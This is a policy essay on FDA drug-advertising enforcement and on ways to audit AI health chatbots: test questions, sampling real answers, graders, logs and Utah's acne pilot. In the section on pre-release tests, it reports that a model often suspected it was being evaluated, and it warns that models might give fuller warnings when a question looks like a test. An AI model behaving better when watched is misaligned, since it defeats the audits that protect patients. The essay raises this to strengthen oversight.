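The FDA said it was already using AI to find and review drug advertisements. Citeline's page for *US FDA To Screen Rx Drug Launch Promos Prior To Initiating Review* reports that layoffs removed lawyers, policy analysts, project managers and social scientists from OPDP, the office that does this work. FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Crackdown on Deceptive Ads* asks whether AI is really supposed to replace them. Latham & Watkins found it unclear how the agency had used AI for the September letters or how people had checked the results, and warned that relying on AI could introduce factual errors into the letters.

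The pace has since slowed, though it remains well above that of 2023. Covington's *FDA Advertising and Promotion Enforcement Activities Update* (2026) lists nine untitled letters and one warning letter from OPDP in the first quarter of 2026. Covington counted ten untitled letters and no warning letters in the second quarter, and two more untitled letters followed in July. At the pace of the first half, OPDP would send about 40 letters in 2026, far fewer than the "hundreds" a year that HHS threatened if companies didn't change their behaviour.

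It is hard to tell whether the FDA's untitled letters have changed drug advertising. In *OPDP Issues Its 20th and 21st Untitled Letters for 2026 (yawn)* (Levy and Koblitz, 2026), two lawyers suggest that sending so many letters may have weakened the effect of each one. In one July letter, the FDA objected to a video saying that patients could use an inhaled antibiotic "in the car" or "anywhere", when the approved instructions call for good lighting and stable conditions. Levy and Koblitz thought the FDA was reading such claims too literally. But the FDA still sends letters about clearer cases. In December 2026, RAPS's *FDA hands Arcutis an untitled letter for Good Morning America segment* reported on one about a television interview in which the gymnast Simone Biles, a paid spokesperson, discussed a drug's benefits without mentioning its risks.

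The consumer group Public Citizen thinks more enforcement can't solve the problem. In July 2026 it asked the FDA to ban consumer advertising of prescription drugs, according to Worst Pills, Best Pills' *Public Citizen Petitions the FDA To Ban Direct-to-Consumer Advertising of Prescription Drugs*.

The FDA has also asked Congress for more power. Under its fiscal 2027 budget request, a drug would count as misbranded if a consumer advertisement lacked fair balance and gave a misleading impression of the drug's approval, uses or benefits. The regulations already require something close to this, but a statute would be harder to challenge. The request also covers advertisements for compounded drugs, which would have to state clearly that the FDA hasn't evaluated the drugs. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FDA Pushes For Broader Powers To Curb Misleading Direct To Consumer Drug* (2026) describes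 the request, along with a Senate bill that would add fines and extend to telehealth companies and social media influencers. The bill was in committee as of April 2026.

### What breaks when the advertisement is a conversation

The video about the inhaled antibiotic seems to have been in use since 2022, judging by its reference number. When the FDA objected four years later, its objection applied to every viewing. A chatbot may give one person an answer about the same drug and never repeat it in quite the same words.

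AI health answers also far outnumber drug advertisements. If each of the 300 million people who ask ChatGPT about health in a week received only one answer, that would still be about 2,000 times the number of promotional pieces OPDP received in all of 2022.

The same question can also get different answers, because one user has mentioned a stroke and another hasn't. Even when the messages are identical, a model usually picks its words partly at random, so it may warn about heart disease one time and not the next. The developer can also change the model, its instructions or its search tool without telling anyone. OpenAI reported a large fall in factual problems over only two months. An audit done at the start of that period would have been badly out of date by the end, and a change for the worse could happen just as fast.

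The FDA has faced a milder version of this problem. In 2014 it issued a draft of *Fulfilling Regulatory Requirements for Postmarketing Submissions of Interactive Promotional Media*, for companies that promote drugs on blogs, social networks and live podcasts. Companies must submit promotional material when they first display it, but social media can change in real time, as the National Law Review explains. The draft proposed monthly reporting. For sites with restricted access, companies would submit all the content related to a discussion, with screenshots, according to Mondaq's *Keeping FDA Up to Date on Your Drug Company's Social Media Activity*.

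A private chat is about as restricted as a site can be. Submitting monthly screenshots might work for a manufacturer's chatbot with a few thousand users, but for ChatGPT it would give the government a huge amount of private medical information. A regulator would instead have to check the system by reviewing a small sample of its answers.

### Test questions before release

A regulator could ask every new model the same set of health questions and, if a model failed too many, refuse its release or demand a fix. For Tavomig, the questions might come from a user with heart disease, a user who takes the drug too often and a user who mentions a stroke ten messages before asking about the dose. The balance checklist could supply part of the marking scheme.

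Testing models on the same set of health questions would find dangerous mistakes before anyone acted on them. It would also let people compare models, which company announcements usually don't. If the questions were public, however, developers could train their models to answer them well without improving on other questions. Keeping most of the questions secret and replacing some each year would help, although a company whose model failed a secret test would reasonably want to see what it got wrong.

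A bigger weakness is that test questions are usually complete and well written. In the trial by Bean and colleagues, models given the whole scenario did far better than people who used the same models, so a pre-release test with full scenarios would have passed systems that failed in ordinary use. The test's format also matters, as it changed how often models seemed to miss emergencies in the study by Fraile Navarro and colleagues.

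Some models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. That evaluation didn't test health answers, and a model that suspects a test won't necessarily behave better. But if a model did give fuller warnings when a question looked like a test, its score wouldn't reliably show what warnings patients get. Test writers can make models less likely to suspect a test by using real patients' messages, including their spelling mistakes.

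### Sampling real conversations

The more direct check is for auditors to review a random sample of real answers after release. The answers are chosen after the model has written them, so it can't respond differently to the questions that will be audited. Those questions also come from real users, so sampling can find failures that nobody thought to test for.

An audit finds problems only after the user has read the answer, and the auditor sees only what the user wrote. If someone types "bad headache, what can I take?" and doesn't mention that it came on in seconds, the auditor can't know that this was an emergency, but can still mark the chatbot down for not asking how the headache began.

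Users' privacy is hard to protect. A company can remove names and addresses from the conversations, but auditors need details such as the user's age, pregnancy and other medicines to judge whether the answer was right. Together, such details may identify someone with a rare disease. Auditors could read the conversations inside the company's systems and take away only the scores. They could also sample only people who agree to it, but people asking about abortion or addiction might mostly refuse, and then few of the answers they get would be checked.

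### How many answers to check

Suppose a chatbot fails in 1% of its answers, with failure defined as omitting a serious risk that applies to the user. The chance that one randomly chosen answer is fine is 0.99. The chance that 300 are all fine is 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

If an auditor checks 300 answers and finds no failures, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the chatbot's failure rate is below about 1%. A chatbot that fails 1% of the time would pass this check slightly less than 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049), and a worse one would pass less often. When no failures are found, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of answers checked, so lowering it to 0.1% requires 3,000 answers without a failure.

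The last column of the table shows what each limit would allow if 300 million people received one health answer each in a week.

| Answers checked, no failures found | Failure rate is probably below | Failures this would still allow each week |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 9 million |
| 300 | 1% | 3 million |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 300,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 30,000 |

At this scale, even a 1% failure rate means that up to three million people a week don't hear about a serious risk. Most of them would come to no harm, since many never take the drug and others hear about the risk from a pharmacist. If one in 1,000 were hurt, that would be up to 3,000 people a week.

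An auditor who finds one bad answer needs to have checked about 475 answers, instead of the 300 that are enough when none are bad, to be equally confident that the failure rate is below 1%. A regulator should fix the sample size in advance so that a company can't keep sampling until the result looks good.

The arithmetic also assumes that each answer is a separate random draw. Asking 10 questions 30 times each gives 300 answers, but it is much weaker evidence, because a model that handles those 10 subjects well may fail on the eleventh. (The widely reported figure for emergencies that ChatGPT Health missed had this weakness.)

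A random sample can also miss an uncommon kind of question. If 1 in 100 health questions is about drug interactions, a sample of 300 will contain about three of them, too few to estimate how often the answers are wrong. The auditor would have to draw 300 answers about interactions separately, and do the same for pregnancy, children's doses and every other subject where mistakes are especially dangerous. Twenty such subjects would take 6,000 answers, and even if the auditor found no mistakes, the audit would show only that the error rate for each subject was below about 1%.

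### Automated graders and the people who check them

A doctor who spent five minutes on each answer would need 250 hours to read 3,000 of them. AI graders can do it in minutes, so any large audit will probably use them. The auditor could also use them to record the chatbot's stated confidence and check how well it matches the chatbot's accuracy.

Graders also make mistakes. In the mental health audit by Flathers and colleagues, the AI judge's figure for referrals was 11 percentage points higher than the human raters'. An error of that size matters little for checking whether most answers include a referral, but it is far too large for distinguishing a failure rate of 1% from one of 0.1%.

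The auditor can measure how much a grader misses by planting answers that clinicians know to be bad. If the grader recognises 80 out of 100, it catches about 80% of failures. Finding none in 3,000 real answers would put the failure rate below about 0.1% with a perfect grader, and below about 0.125% with this one (0.1% divided by 0.8). This works only if the planted mistakes resemble the real ones, because a grader that easily spots a missing warning about heart attacks may still miss a plausible wrong dose.

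Clinicians should also read every answer the grader flags. If it wrongly flags 2% of good answers, 3,000 good answers would produce about 60 false alarms, which would take about five hours to read. Clinicians should also read some of the answers it passes, because a grader and a chatbot trained on similar text may make the same factual errors.

The grader should be independent of the models it scores, so that a regulator doesn't have to wonder whether the results are fair. In IatroBench, one of the six models tested also produced the scores, and it did best on omissions, though that result may have been fair.

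### Logs, incident reports and retesting

If someone is hurt after following a chatbot's answer, investigators need to know what the chatbot said. A useful log would contain the conversation, the version of the model, the developer's hidden instructions and any web pages the chatbot consulted. Without the last two, investigators couldn't tell whether the model made up a dose or copied it from a bad website. Somebody has to review the logs to find a problem, and keeping them for years creates another store of private medical information. A company could keep full logs for a limited period and save them for longer only after a complaint.

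Incident reports can reveal failures too rare for a sample to catch. An error that killed one person for every 10 million answers would kill 30 people a week at 300 million answers a week. A sample of 3,000 answers would have only a 0.03% chance of including a fatal one, but a hospital that saw two similar poisonings might notice the pattern and report it.

But people report only the problems they recognise. Someone who skips a needed test because a chatbot's answer was reassuring may never connect the answer to any harm that follows, and their doctor may not ask about it. OPDP has an advantage because it receives complaints from doctors, consumers, law firms and rival drug companies, who can all see the same advertisement, while hardly anyone except the user sees a chatbot's answer. The number of reports is also a poor measure of safety, because it can rise when more people use the product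 or a case is in the news.

Models change, so they would need to be retested. After each update, the developer would run the same questions through the old and new versions and look for answers that got worse. Large changes are easy to find this way, but small ones take many more answers to detect. To have an 80% chance of noticing that the failure rate had doubled from 1% to 2%, a tester would need about 2,300 independent answers from each version. For minor updates, a regulator might accept a shorter test limited to the most dangerous subjects. The regulator would also have to define what counts as an update, because a new search tool or a single changed line in the instructions can affect answers as much as a new model.

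None of these methods is enough alone, and the first two should probably come before the others. Test questions can stop a bad model from reaching the public, and random samples show whether the test was valid.

### Utah's acne pilot

Utah is testing one way of combining them. In a state-approved pilot that began on 5 October 2026, Nolla Health's AI system can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit (Becker's Hospital Review, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026). A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

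The order is sensible because the patients who face the least-tested system get the most protection. If the first 100 prescriptions contained no errors, the error rate would probably be below 3%, and after 500 without an error, it would probably be below 0.6%. A rate of 0.6% may be good enough here, since the AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients put on their skin, but it would be alarming in a chatbot that answers questions about blood thinners.

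A rule for general chatbots modelled on the pilot would also need to send a system back to an earlier stage if its errors exceeded an agreed level or it had a major update. 500 good decisions by the previous model are little evidence that the updated one is reliable. Doctors can't approve a general chatbot's first answers on every subject, so the nearest equivalent would be for the company to open up one subject at a time, starting with a limited number of users.

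### Who would do the enforcing

The FDA knows the most about drug risks and how to explain them. It has the approved labelling, decades of experiments and an office that judges the net impression of drug promotion. HHS listed "AI-generated health content and chatbot interactions" among the things the campaign would cover, but its plan was about pharmaceutical promotion. An unsponsored answer from a general chatbot remains outside drug-advertising law, and often outside device law too. Congress could change this. In the autumn of 2026 a senator released draft legislation to give the FDA new authority over AI, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*. Even with new authority, the FDA's promotion office would need many more people, because it sent five letters in a year and later lost staff.

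The Federal Trade Commission can already act against AI companies, because its authority over unfair or deceptive practices covers most industries. It can also demand the documents an auditor would want. In mid-October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to its models' design.

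This investigation is about safety in general, and it isn't a finding that anybody broke the law. Under its proposed policy, the FTC would also have a much stronger case against a company whose logs contradicted its advertising than against one that made no promises and whose chatbot didn't mention heart disease.

States can move faster. They license doctors, can approve experiments like Utah's, and can sue, as Pennsylvania did over a chatbot that allegedly claimed to be a psychiatrist. But a company facing dozens of different audits would spend a lot of effort on paperwork, and federal officials are trying to override many state AI laws.

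Of these routes, only private lawsuits can compensate the person who was hurt. They can also force a company to hand over any logs it kept. But they come late, and the victim must realise what happened and prove that the answer caused it. If three million people each faced a slightly higher risk, most of them would have nothing to sue over.

A health agency could reasonably write the tests and set the passing marks, while the FTC pursues companies that lie about their results. The FDA is the obvious choice for questions about medicines, but it has less claim to expertise on whether a chatbot should tell someone with a headache to go to hospital.

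### Rules that test what users understand

Many people who have seen a drug commercial or a cookie banner will reasonably expect any disclosure rule to produce more text that nobody reads. If the rule says "include a warning", the easiest way to comply is to put the same paragraph under every answer, and the company's lawyers will prefer a long one.

The FDA judges an advertisement by its net impression, which offers some protection. Arnall Golden Gregory's *Don't Stop Me Now* (2026), a law firm's review of recent letters, concludes that disclaimers and fine print don't correct an advertisement that misleads overall. The video about the inhaled antibiotic included some information about how to use the drug, but OPDP decided that this didn't correct the claim about using it anywhere. Under the same standard, boilerplate wouldn't help a chatbot company. The company might also have trouble predicting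 what OPDP would object to, which is the complaint Levy and Koblitz make.

A performance-based rule would be more predictable, because it sets a result and lets the company decide how to achieve it. For Tavomig, the rule might require that at least 80% of users can say who shouldn't take the drug after reading the chatbot's answer. The company could use a table, a question, bold type or a single good sentence. Adding useless text wouldn't raise the percentage, and might lower it by making the useful part harder to find.

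Such a test is practical. Krishnamurti and colleagues ran a similar one on their mifepristone leaflets. Readers of the version with added numbers scored higher, although every version contained the answers. An inspector checking only for required statements would have passed every version. With 400 participants, a score of 80% would have a margin of error of about four percentage points, so a regulator could tell a clear pass from a clear failure.

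The FDA hasn't gone this far with drug advertisements. Its 2023 rule is meant to make advertisements understandable, but the rule's standards describe the advertisement itself, such as its letter size and the pace of the voice. Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Maybe) I Can See More Clearly Now* explains that the agency's guidance doesn't require companies to test advertisements with focus groups, although the firm suggests considering it.

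Companies could game a comprehension test too, by recruiting unusually careful readers or training the chatbot to repeat whichever facts the test covers. The regulator should therefore change the questions and choose the participants, including people with little education and people reading on a phone. It should also ask participants what they would do after reading the chatbot's answer, as well as what the answer contained.

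A reader can also understand an answer that is wrong. If the chatbot wrongly says that Tavomig is safe after a stroke, a clear, friendly reply will score higher on comprehension than a muddled one and do more harm. So the regulator has to use the random samples to check accuracy, and the test with readers should include some wrong answers to see whether the warnings help people reject them. Designing this experiment takes social scientists, and OPDP lost some of its own in the 2025 layoffs.
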